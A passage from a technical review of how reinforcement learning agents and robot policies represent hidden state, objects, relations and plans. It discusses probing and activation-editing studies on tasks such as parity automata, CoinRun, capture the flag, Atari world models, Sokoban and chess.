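For parity, $\sigma$ is 0, so with $c = 0.5$ the bound halves with each step back from the end, and ten steps before the end it is about a thousandth of its value at the last step. For the five-state counter, $\sigma$ is about 0.81, and ten steps before the end the bound is still 37% of its value at the last step. The bound is loose for the counter, because the state's actual influence on the outcome roughly halves with each random symbol.

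The proof assumes that the agent's later choices don't depend on the earlier choice or on the symbols that follow it. This is roughly true of an untrained network, but not of one that has begun to respond to the symbols. The result therefore helps explain why learning starts slowly, but it doesn't show that learning is impossible. The last choice still directly affects the reward, but the agent can use it well only if its memory already holds the parity. While the agent's other choices are still random, forgetting even one earlier random symbol makes the rest of the count useless.

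T-Maze also requires a long memory, but the networks usually learned it. The difference is that nothing in the corridor changes where the treasure is, so the first observation is as useful at the junction as it was at the start. So how long a network has to remember something seems to matter less than whether random events keep changing it.

### When a simple memory is enough

The memory that these tasks require can be very simple, as Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. A linear memory multiplies its old contents by a matrix and adds something computed from the new input. Bayes' rule is not linear in general. If we leave out the normalisation and take logarithms, the belief update becomes

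$$w' = \log\big(T e^{w}\big) + \ell(o),$$

where $w$ lists the logarithm of each state's weight, $T$ contains the transition probabilities and $\ell(o)$ lists the logarithm of the observation's probability in each state. If every state leads to exactly one next state and no two states merge, $T$ only reorders the list. The logarithm and the exponential then cancel, and the update is simply $w' = Tw + \ell(o)$.

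For example, suppose a pedestrian never turns around and the sensor reads her heading correctly 80% of the time. Each reading of "approaching" multiplies the odds that she is approaching by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so updating the memory only requires adding $\log 4$. Two such readings take even odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

If she sometimes turns around, older readings should count for less. The exact update is no longer linear, but a memory that shrinks its old contents by a small fixed fraction at each step comes close. If surprises such as turning around have a probability proportional to a small number $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues prove that the fraction of steps in which this memory identifies the wrong state is at most of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The exact belief has an error of the same order. At the other extreme, if she turns around half the time, earlier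 readings give no information about her present heading, so a policy that reacts only to the latest reading is as good as any.

A linear memory can track a permutation automaton exactly if it applies a different reordering for each symbol. The tasks that Allchin's networks most often failed to learn therefore need only a short list of numbers and a rule for reordering it, but this rule is hard to find from reward.

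Zhao and colleagues' experiment also shows a gap between what a memory can hold and what it learns from reward. Their agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and detects only which of four beacons is strongest. When the researchers gave an agent a linear memory of 12 numbers, built from the rules of the game, it quickly learned to play well. Agents that had to learn a standard linear memory from reward ended with lower returns, even with 256 numbers.

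### Missing the state and failing to use it

Allchin separates two ways in which an agent can fail. In a perception gap, the network could represent the state, but after training on reward a probe cannot recover it. In a planning gap, the probe recovers the state, but the agent still plays badly. (In Endsley's terms, the first is really a failure of comprehension, since the agent perceives every symbol and fails to combine them.)

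The clearest perception gap came from the rule for the check digit in product barcodes, an automaton with 20 states and 10 symbols. A network trained on the true states identified them perfectly. The network trained on reward fell short of the best possible score by 0.82, and the probe did only 0.03 better than guessing. The example of a planning gap is a task whose sequence must end in 1000. The probe beat guessing by 0.62, but the agent scored only 0.41. However, the state in this task depends on just the last four symbols, so representing it is much easier than keeping a count.

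An observer watching the agents play could not have told these cases apart. Among nine tasks with scores of 0.75 or less, the probe's advantage over guessing ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. High reward is thus a fairly good sign that a network has learned the state in these tasks, but a network with low reward may have learned it too.

A planning gap also does not show whether the policy uses the state that the probe finds. Allchin edited the activations of five networks trained to end a sequence in 101, moving them along the direction the probe had found. The networks switched to the action that suited the new state in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In seven networks that had learned the state with the help of an extra loss, the edit worked in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. Some policies therefore act on the state,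 while in others the probe can read the state but it seems to have little effect on the action.

### What repaired the failures

Allchin tried several remedies on the five-state counter. One added an action that leaves the automaton in its current state, so that an agent in an accepting state can stay there whenever it is in control. Another added an observation at each step that showed the true state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. In some runs the network also had to predict this observation before receiving it.

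| Five-state counter | Score | State |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| With a "stay" action | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| With the extra observation | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| With the extra observation and its prediction | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the occasional observation of the state. Predicting it raised the probe's result to that of a network trained with the true states as labels, and raised the score on much longer sequences from 0.61 to 0.80. Predicting the extra observation did not help when it was pure noise. Predicting the ordinary symbols on parity and mod 3 did not help either, because the environment draws them independently of the state. A prediction loss can therefore teach a network about hidden things only if they affect what it will observe. A driving network that has to predict its next frames could learn about the pedestrian behind the van because she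 eventually steps out. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that face real uncertainty, and compares what they learn with the exact belief.

Allchin also tried adding a more informative reward, computed from the true state at every step. The probe's advantage over guessing then reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod 3, about the same as with training on the true states. The blind agents' progress reward may have helped them in a similar way.

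*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a more varied setting. The agents explored 60 small grid worlds, saw only the nearest squares, and earned a reward only if they completed a task whose goal and rules they had to discover. Training with PPO alone did not make it easy to decode from the network which stage of the task the agent had reached, or even whether the target was in view. Both became easy to decode when the network also had to predict a short description of the agent's state, covering its position, goal, current sub-goal, progress and what it was carrying. The extra loss improved performance on every task of medium difficulty, but neither method solved the hardest ones. Because most of the labels came from the simulator, the network was explicitly taught to assess the situation, so the results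 do not show that reward alone would have taught it to do so.

Nearly all the agents in these studies worked with symbols, coordinates or simple readings, in environments with few states or simple rules. A driving network has to recognise a pedestrian in an image before it can remember her, and recognition and memory may interact. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied memory in robot policies that work from images in *MotionMEM*, although these policies learned by copying demonstrations and not from reward. The robots' tasks included repeating a route they had been shown and finding an object after several had changed places. With eight past frames as their only memory, the robots succeeded in 32% of episodes. Adding compressed summaries of short video clips raised this to 48% when the network that produced the summaries learned only from errors in the robot's actions, and to 54% when it learned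 to reconstruct each clip from its first frame.

To test whether the policy used these summaries, Fu and colleagues replaced the summaries of one movement in a demonstrated route with those from a recording that differed only in that movement. At the later stages of the route, the robot made the substituted movement in 87% of runs, although its stored frames still came from the original demonstration. This is stronger evidence that a policy acts on its memory than any of the decoding results from blind agents or T-Maze. But a demonstration supplies a correct action at every step, which is far more guidance than a reward at the end.

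## Whether policies trained on pixels encode objects and relations

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first paper on the Atari network, compared its agents with an earlier program whose hand-written detector found the type and location of each object on the screen. The new agents received only raw screenshots and so had to "learn to detect objects on their own". Their scores alone do not show that they did, because a policy might score well using patterns of pixels that do not correspond to objects.

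Researchers have since looked for representations of objects in image networks trained only on reward, in networks trained with auxiliary losses as well, and in world models trained to predict what an agent would observe next. The difference matters for implicit assessment, since a world model may represent an object only because it has to predict images that contain it. Many recent robot policies belong to none of these groups because they learn by copying demonstrations.

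### Reading the memory of Atari games

An Atari 2600 game stores variables such as the ball's position in the console's 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used commented source code to identify which byte holds which variable in 22 games, which gave them about 300 variables with a true value for every frame. They then trained linear probes to read these values from image networks that had learned in various ways without reward. The table gives the probes' F1 scores (maximum 1), which combine how often an answer is right with how many of the true cases the probe finds.

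| Variables | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | Predicting the next frame | Contrastive training | Training on the true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects, such as a ball | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's figure | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and other displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

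In contrastive training, the network learns to distinguish pairs of consecutive frames from pairs of unrelated frames, here patch by patch. Probes of the untrained network do well on displays and fairly well on larger objects, so a successful probe for these is weak evidence that training has added anything. Small objects are a harder test. Getting the few pixels of a ball wrong barely increases the error of a network that predicts whole frames, but a policy that ignores the ball in Breakout soon loses the game. We might therefore expect a network trained on reward to learn about the ball even if it learns nothing about the background.

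In an appendix, Anand and colleagues probed agents trained from reward with the PPO algorithm and found that the agents' features did worse than the baselines, a result they call preliminary. It counts against the idea that a policy encodes everything on the screen, but an average over all variables does not show whether the policy encodes the few that affect its reward. The probes also had to predict the exact byte value, with no credit for a near miss, and a policy may need only the ball's rough position.

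Training on prediction also allows shortcuts. In Boxing, a simpler contrastive method encoded the clock well (0.79) but hardly encoded the opponent's horizontal position (0.15). The clock changes steadily, so the method could match up frames using the clock alone.

### Objects in a policy trained by reward alone

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, obtained clearer results with CoinRun, a game in which a figure runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates a new layout for every level. They trained a network with PPO for about two billion steps, rewarding it only with a fixed bonus for collecting the coin. The network had no memory and received a single 64 by 64 pixel image at each step, with the figure's speed drawn in one corner. It failed about one level in 200.

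For each activation in a layer, Hilton and colleagues calculated how much it raised or lowered the network's estimate of success. They then reduced these contributions to a few directions in the space of activations. In the third of the five convolutional layers, separate directions responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Another responded to "agent or enemy moving right", so it did not distinguish the agent from enemies that kill it. The agent is always in the centre of the image, so later layers could tell them apart by position, but the direction itself seems to respond to appearance more than to role in the game.

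Such attributions are close relatives of saliency maps, so the edits that followed are more important. To blind the network to a feature with direction $v$, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that it in effect received

$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

in place of $h$. They then tested each edited network on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Levels failed at a buzzsaw | At an enemy moving left | At an enemy moving right |
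|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly caused the failure that its label predicted, which a general disturbance of the network would not do. This is good evidence that a policy trained only on reward can encode particular objects and use that information. However, the edit did not completely blind the network to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed at them in 32.20% of levels. The edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that invisibility caused, so the network must have other ways of detecting a buzzsaw.

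The network also misidentified objects, which a system that represents objects should be able to do. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network misidentified it as a coin. Another time, the network misidentified the agent's own crouching figure as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's actions, so they show that misidentified features can change the value estimate, but not that they can change behaviour.

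These features amount to perception in a modest sense. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, which work on the game's few images but might fail on others. A feature that detects coins also doesn't show that the agent's goal is to reach the coin, since other CoinRun agents have learned to run to the right whether or not the coin is there.

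Features were easier to interpret in networks trained on more varied levels. The researchers trained further networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of them judged how consistently each network's features picked out relevant objects. On average, they found 20% of the features interpretable with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. Success on new levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The interpretability percentages are rough because the judgments were subjective and the judges could partly guess which network they were looking at. A plausible explanation is that networks trained on reward learn about objects only when memorising is not enough. With 100 levels, the network seems to have memorised how long each level lasts, using background objects as cues. Networks trained on Atari games, which vary much less, may therefore be less likely to learn about objects.

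In *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget*, Beeching, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent agent on reward alone in a 3D maze containing red and green items. The agent had to collect the items that matched the colour of a large object at the centre. In one episode, many of its memory units changed abruptly at step 21, when this object first came into view. A t-SNE map of 2,000 memory states from 100 episodes showed three groups, which the researchers identified as exploring, collecting red items and collecting green items.

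The memory seems to store what the task is. However, Beeching and colleagues did not train a probe or edit the memory, and an agent that has seen a red object goes on to approach red items, so the groups could also stay separate because the agent sees different images later. The agent also doesn't need to represent the relation "same colour as the central object", because with two colours it needs only two fixed habits and a way to switch between them. Testing the trained agent with a third colour would show whether it had learned to match colours.

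### Who holds the flag

The best-known evidence that an agent trained on pixels encodes relations is in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). The agents played capture the flag, in which each team tries to carry the other team's flag to its own base. Each agent received a first-person view of 84 by 84 pixels and had a recurrent memory. The agents won more often than experienced human players on maps new to both.

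The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied them to the past, present and future, which gave 200 features. They trained linear probes to predict these features from the agent's memory in 4.5 million game situations. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 50% for guessing. For "both flags are away from their bases and nobody is carrying them", the probe scored 91% on this agent and 70% on an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

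One unit was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many units, and by about 200,000 games a single unit encoded it. Holding is a relation between a player and a flag, and it affects what the agent should do, so encoding it is comprehension in Endsley's sense.

Jaderberg and colleagues overstate the case when they attribute the agents' knowledge "purely" to reinforcement learning. Two auxiliary losses, one for predicting reward and one for learning to change parts of the image, also shaped the same layers. Each agent also learned its own weighting of 13 kinds of game event, which made its rewards much richer than the final result alone.

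The unit may also have been responding to the flag status that the game shows on the screen, since the agent's value estimate was sensitive to on-screen information. A unit that depended only on this indicator could respond just as reliably as one that inferred from the scene who has the flag. The unit might also reflect the agent's own behaviour, because for part of the training the agents tended to follow a teammate who was carrying the flag. Researchers could test the first possibility by hiding the indicator, and the second by comparing moments when the agent does the same thing with and without a flag carrier on its team.

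### Positions and velocities in world models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL*, Zhang (2026) probed two models that learn to predict Atari frames. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND gradually turns noise into the next frame. The table gives the $R^2$ of the best linear probe for each variable in Breakout. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A negative value means the probe did worse than that on new frames.

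| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the results for the ball show that the models make anything easier for a probe to read, since a probe can already read the paddle and the game score almost perfectly from the pixels. In IRIS, the part that compresses single frames reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position before any prediction, and the transformer adds 0.02. Zhang's untrained model is a weak baseline, because it scored below −1 even for the paddle and the game score. Anand and colleagues' untrained networks did much better.

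Zhang also pushed the hidden states of IRIS along the directions found by the probes. Larger pushes changed the predicted symbols more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but larger pushes in almost any direction would probably change the output more, and Zhang did not compare them with random directions. The measure also covers only how much the prediction changed. A better test would check whether the predicted ball moved to the place the edit specified.

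Yao and colleagues came closer to such a test by measuring whether edits made predicted scenes more accurate. In the survival game Crafter, replacing DIAMOND's activations with those computed from the real image immediately improved accuracy by 15.2 points. The better of two probe-based edits improved it by only 0.9 points. For CoinRun, the figures were 7.6 and 3.1 points. A direction that lets us read out an object is therefore often a poor guide to how the model encodes that object.

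An agent also needs velocity to tell an approaching pedestrian from a departing one. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (October 2026), Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared how well three world models encode positions and velocities in simple physical tasks, such as swinging up a pole hinged to a cart. They used nonlinear probes and reported each error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets. Errors were mostly between 0% and 7% for positions and between 3% and 22% for velocities. Models that learned from pixels had much larger velocity errors than models that received the true physical state.

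But the agents did not always need accurate velocities. One of the models, TD-MPC2, learns from reward and from predicting its own future activations. Giving it the true velocities on the cart and pole reduced its velocity error from 11.5% to 1.9% but changed its reward little. The two models trained for a task could earn high reward while predicting poorly even a few steps ahead.

To find out how this was possible, the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and values and choose actions, and planned using only its predictions. When the model had learned from pixels, reward fell sharply in two of the three tasks, because the removed parts had been compensating for the poor predictions. So a world model can encode an object's position accurately while the agent's account of the scene is inaccurate, and the agent can still act well. This fits the third answer, since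 the system as a whole was as accurate as the reward required.

### When a relation is more than two positions

Suppose that a layer encodes the horizontal positions of a cup and a plate, and that linear probes can read both:

$$x_1 = u_1\cdot h + b_1, \qquad x_2 = u_2\cdot h + b_2.$$

The difference is then

$$x_1 - x_2 = (u_1-u_2)\cdot h + b_1 - b_2,$$

which is another weighted sum of the same activations. A linear probe for "the cup is left of the plate" will succeed, although nothing in the network has compared the two objects. Once positions are readable in this way, decoding "left of" or "behind" adds nothing.

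Other relations provide a real test. One is whether the pedestrian at position $x$ is on a crossing whose centre $q$ may move, which is true if $|x-q|<2$. She is on it when $(x,q)$ is (0, 0) or (8, 8), and off it when $(x,q)$ is (8, 0) or (0, 8). Any linear score in $x$ and $q$ has the same total over the first two cases as over the last two, because each value of $x$ and each value of $q$ occurs once in each pair. The score therefore cannot be positive for both of the first two and negative for both of the last two, which is the exclusive-or problem again.

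If a linear probe on a hidden layer sorts the four cases correctly, the layer must contain more than linear codes for the two positions. The same test can be used for the relations "inside" and "between". An untrained copy of the network is again a necessary comparison.

Some relations between objects cannot be inferred from their positions, as Steinberg argued for situation assessment in general. In Ms. Pac-Man, a nearby ghost is usually a threat, but the player can eat it for a short time after eating a special pill. A probe that distinguishes these two situations when all positions are the same is detecting more than geometry. But it may be detecting only their value, since one is bad for the player and the other is good.

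In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) decoded relations from OpenVLA, a robot policy that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement. OpenVLA is built on a language model and was trained on nearly a million demonstrations. The researchers trained linear probes on all 33 hidden layers for "behind", "in front of", "left of", "right of", "inside" and "on", and accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers.

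This is less informative than it sounds. Four of the six relations follow directly from the objects' positions, and the study did not compare the probes with ones that used positions alone. The 50 recorded episodes came from ten tasks in which only two bowls changed their starting places. The researchers discarded labels that had the same value in more than 99% of frames, but a relation that holds in 5% of frames would pass this filter, and a probe that always output "no" for it would be 95% accurate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of variation made the probes' task much easier.

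### Encoded relations that hardly affect the action

*STAGE* (2026) tests this more carefully in agents that follow instructions. The instructions identified the target object by a relation instead of by name, so the agent had to combine the words with the image to find it. A probe on the hidden states detected the change of target between the two cases in all 180 test pairs. It still detected the change in 59% of pairs when the image was removed and in 66% when the image was wrong, which shows how much a probe can get from the wording and from regularities in the data.

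The agent's own action reflected the change in only 9% of pairs, and in 6% of the 100 cases where the probe demonstrably needed the image. The probe's perfect score on those 100 cases means little, because the researchers selected cases it had got right. The hidden states thus contained enough information to identify the object the relation referred to, but this information had little influence on the agent's actions. The probe, which had learned from labelled examples, may also have done some of the combining itself.

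In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in four robot policies when the instruction named the object directly. They left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, which the robot could see and reach. In simulation, the policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the policies also controlled a real robot, with similar results. Linear probes still recovered the requested object with high accuracy.

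The policies could respond to language. In one set of tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced a policy's success from 98% to 12%. The policies probably went for the original object because robot data often pair each scene with one target, so the scene alone predicts the demonstrated action. Training on prediction did not prevent this, since two of the four policies had also learned to predict future images and still went for the original object in more than 96% of trials.

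These policies learned from demonstrations. A reward for picking up the right object might have corrected them, but only if the training instructions named different objects in the same scene. If each scene always had the same target, a policy could ignore the instruction and still earn full reward.

Reinforcement learning is now a common second stage of training for such robots. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares probes of a robot policy before and after this stage, but the probes predict whether an attempt will succeed, not which objects are present or how they are related. On one set of tasks, the probes ranked a successful attempt above a failed one with a probability of 98.6% before reinforcement learning and 97.4% after it. The policy already had this signal after learning from demonstrations, so reward did not create it.

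### Networks built to compare objects

Relational architectures answer the propositional objection by applying the same comparison to every pair of objects. In 2018, Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind built such a mechanism, called attention, into a reinforcement learning agent that worked from images. If the list $e_i$ describes object $i$, attention replaces it with

$$e_i' = \sum_j a_{ij}\,V e_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Qe_i\cdot Ke_j)}{\sum_k \exp(Qe_i\cdot Ke_k)}.$$

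The weight $a_{ij}$ determines how much object $j$ contributes to the new description of object $i$. The learned matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the same for all pairs, so anything they capture about the first pedestrian and the crossing also applies to the fifth pedestrian.

*SlotVLA* (2025) describes a robot policy that condenses the many patches of a camera image into two small sets of descriptions, one for objects and one for relations. The policy chooses its action using both sets, along with the instruction and the state of the robot's body. Researchers therefore know where to look for relations, but calling part of a network "relations" does not determine what that part encodes after training, so the relation descriptions need the same probes and edits as any other hidden layer.

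A network with no component for comparing pairs of objects may still encode relations. The capture-the-flag agent had no such component, yet it developed a unit for "my teammate is holding the flag". That relation always involves the same two participants, though, so a single fixed unit is enough. A harder test would use a relation whose participants vary. Researchers could train a plain network and a relational one on the same reward, leave certain pairs of pedestrian and crossing out of the training scenes, and then test both networks on those pairs. If the plain network braked correctly, and a probe trained on the familiar pairs also worked on the new ones, the network would have learned the relation without a special architecture.

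## Whether policies anticipate what comes next

A car that recognises an approaching pedestrian must also predict where she will be when the car reaches the crossing. This is projection, Endsley's third level of situation awareness. Much of the evidence for projection in trained networks concerns only what the agent will do, not what will happen around it. If a car always stops at the same white line, a probe may be able to decode its next stop from the network's activations even if the network doesn't predict what pedestrians will do.

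### Destinations and objectives

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, an early attempt to read agents' forecasts about others, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents on the simple task of covering three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Each agent received 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. At each of the 25 steps in an episode, a linear probe predicted which landmark another agent would end up at. The probe was right 50% to 70% of the time from the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It was less accurate from the input and the second hidden layer, and no better than chance from the agent's actions.

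Part of this score may come from the agent's own destination, which the probes could also decode. If the three agents end up at different landmarks, knowing one agent's destination is enough to guess another's correctly half the time. The agents also had no memory and did not receive each other's velocities, so any forecast had to be based on positions, such as which agent was nearest to each landmark. A linear probe cannot compare distances using raw coordinates, which may be why the probes did better on the hidden layer than on the input.

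Agents can also coordinate without forecasts if their partners have fixed habits. With the standard training method, one agent took the third landmark in 99% of successful episodes. When two scripted partners left only the first landmark free for it, the team covered all three in 5% of episodes, and when they left only the second, the team did so in 2%. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the agents' roles during training before they used the probes.

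Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked much further ahead. OpenAI Five is a set of recurrent networks that learned Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to invade each other's base over about 40 minutes. The researchers trained decoders to predict from a network's memory whether a team would soon destroy a certain building or reach a certain place. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label at time $t$ is

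$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t),$$

so it is 1 just before the event and smaller the further away the event is. With $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$ and about 7.5 steps per second, it is 0.78 half a minute before the event and 0.61 a minute before. Training used pieces of play only 34 seconds long, which often ended before the event. In that case the decoder's own prediction at the end of the piece replaced the missing label, much as the Atari network's estimate of the next value enters its own target.

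The decoders detected objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and further ahead when the agents had trained for longer. Predictions of the objectives of the agent's own team stopped improving early in training, but predictions of the enemy's objectives improved until the end. The enemy's objectives are better evidence of projection because the agent does not choose them, although the enemy in the 1,000 test games was the same program as the agent.

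This evidence is weaker than it looks. The decoders had their own hidden layers, so they may have done some of the forecasting. Raiman and colleagues did not compare them with decoders trained on the game data that the agent received. Those decoders might also have predicted some events, since a team gathered near a tower, for example, will probably attack it. The researchers also did not edit the agent's memory to test whether the agent's actions depended on what the decoders read.

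### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward over 250 million steps, with no component built to predict how the board would change. The agent receives seven numbers for each square of an 8 by 8 grid. Its three recurrent layers run three times, called ticks, before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, so its memory has the same layout as the board.

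Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square. One is whether the agent will step onto it again and, if so, from which direction. The other is whether the agent will push a box off it and, if so, which way. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. A linear probe that read only the 32 numbers the network stores for a square predicted both facts far better than a probe trained on the raw input. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the input probe a lot but barely helped the hidden-layer probe, apparently because the network had already brought the relevant information from elsewhere on the board to that square.

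Together, the values for all squares form a route for each box and a path for the agent. To see how these plans develop, the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks with an unchanged board. Over these ticks, the plans read from its memory matched its later behaviour increasingly well. The agent received no new information, so the improvement came from computation. It passes Ginsberg's test for cognitive behaviour because it can do better with more effort.

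Some agents gain extra time to plan by delaying their moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a recurrent agent and found that giving it six extra computation steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without these steps, the agent sometimes walked in circles before making an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times. Probes of the network predicted the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

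To test whether the agent acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits that used random vectors of similar size.

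| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers specified only part of the long route and the agent had to complete it, which makes the result stronger than if they had dictated every move. However, in the last layer, the random vectors' success rate on agent routes had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some of them must have worked quite often. The researchers also designed the levels so that an agent kept off one route had an obvious alternative.

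The edits worked less well on ordinary hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) changed a box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time, but the agent's own direction only 7.1% of the time. Many box edits failed because the new push would have trapped the box. The success rate for boxes rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The agent's resistance to bad pushes suggests that its choice also depends on what a push would lead to.

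### Routes that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues noticed that the plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several routes growing at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which finds a route by working from both ends until the two parts meet. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the mechanism in the network's weights.

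The memory consists of channels, each with one number per square. In a "right" channel, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right. For a single corridor, a simplified version of the update is

$$p_{\text{new}}(i) = p(i) + w\,p(i-1) + w\,p(i+1) + b(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the channel's activation at square $i$, $w$ is a positive weight and $b(i)$ is negative at walls and other places where the route has to stop. Suppose that a box stands on square 1 and the target is square 5. The input first activates square 1, where the box is, and square 4, from which a push to the right would reach the target. In the next update, the activation spreads forward from 1 to 2 and backward from 4 to 3, which completes the route.

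If a wall blocks a route, the negative number at the wall spreads back and erases the route's last steps. Other weights pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route can turn a corner. When two routes conflict, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other.

A push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the weights shift the activation in the same way. The weights therefore contain part of a model of the game's rules, although training never required the network to predict the board. The agent also depends on its route channels. Erasing what 59 route channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 level. The researchers found similar weights in four other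 trained networks.

### Why this counts as planning

Bush and colleagues define planning as forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does. The probes and edits give good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is less direct. In several examples, the agent first formed an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one or assigned a box to a different target.

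The study of the weights shows how this can happen, since obstacles erase the routes that run into them. But rejecting an impossible route is simpler than comparing the outcomes of two possible ones. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined "search" as a process that generates several plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted value. They found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. The agent does seem to plan by Bush and colleagues' definition, if checking whether a route is feasible counts as evaluation.

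The result is also good evidence of a limited kind of projection. The plans include the movements of boxes, so the network represents more than its own next moves. But nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it, so the whole future of the board follows from the agent's moves and the effects of pushing. A driver, by contrast, can't predict where pedestrians will be just from knowing the planned route.

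### Look-ahead in a chess network

In chess, a policy also faces an opponent. The program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The paper used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has one winning line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

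A probe predicted the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network. To test whether this square matters for the first move, Jenner and colleagues replaced its activations with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. One attention weight often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

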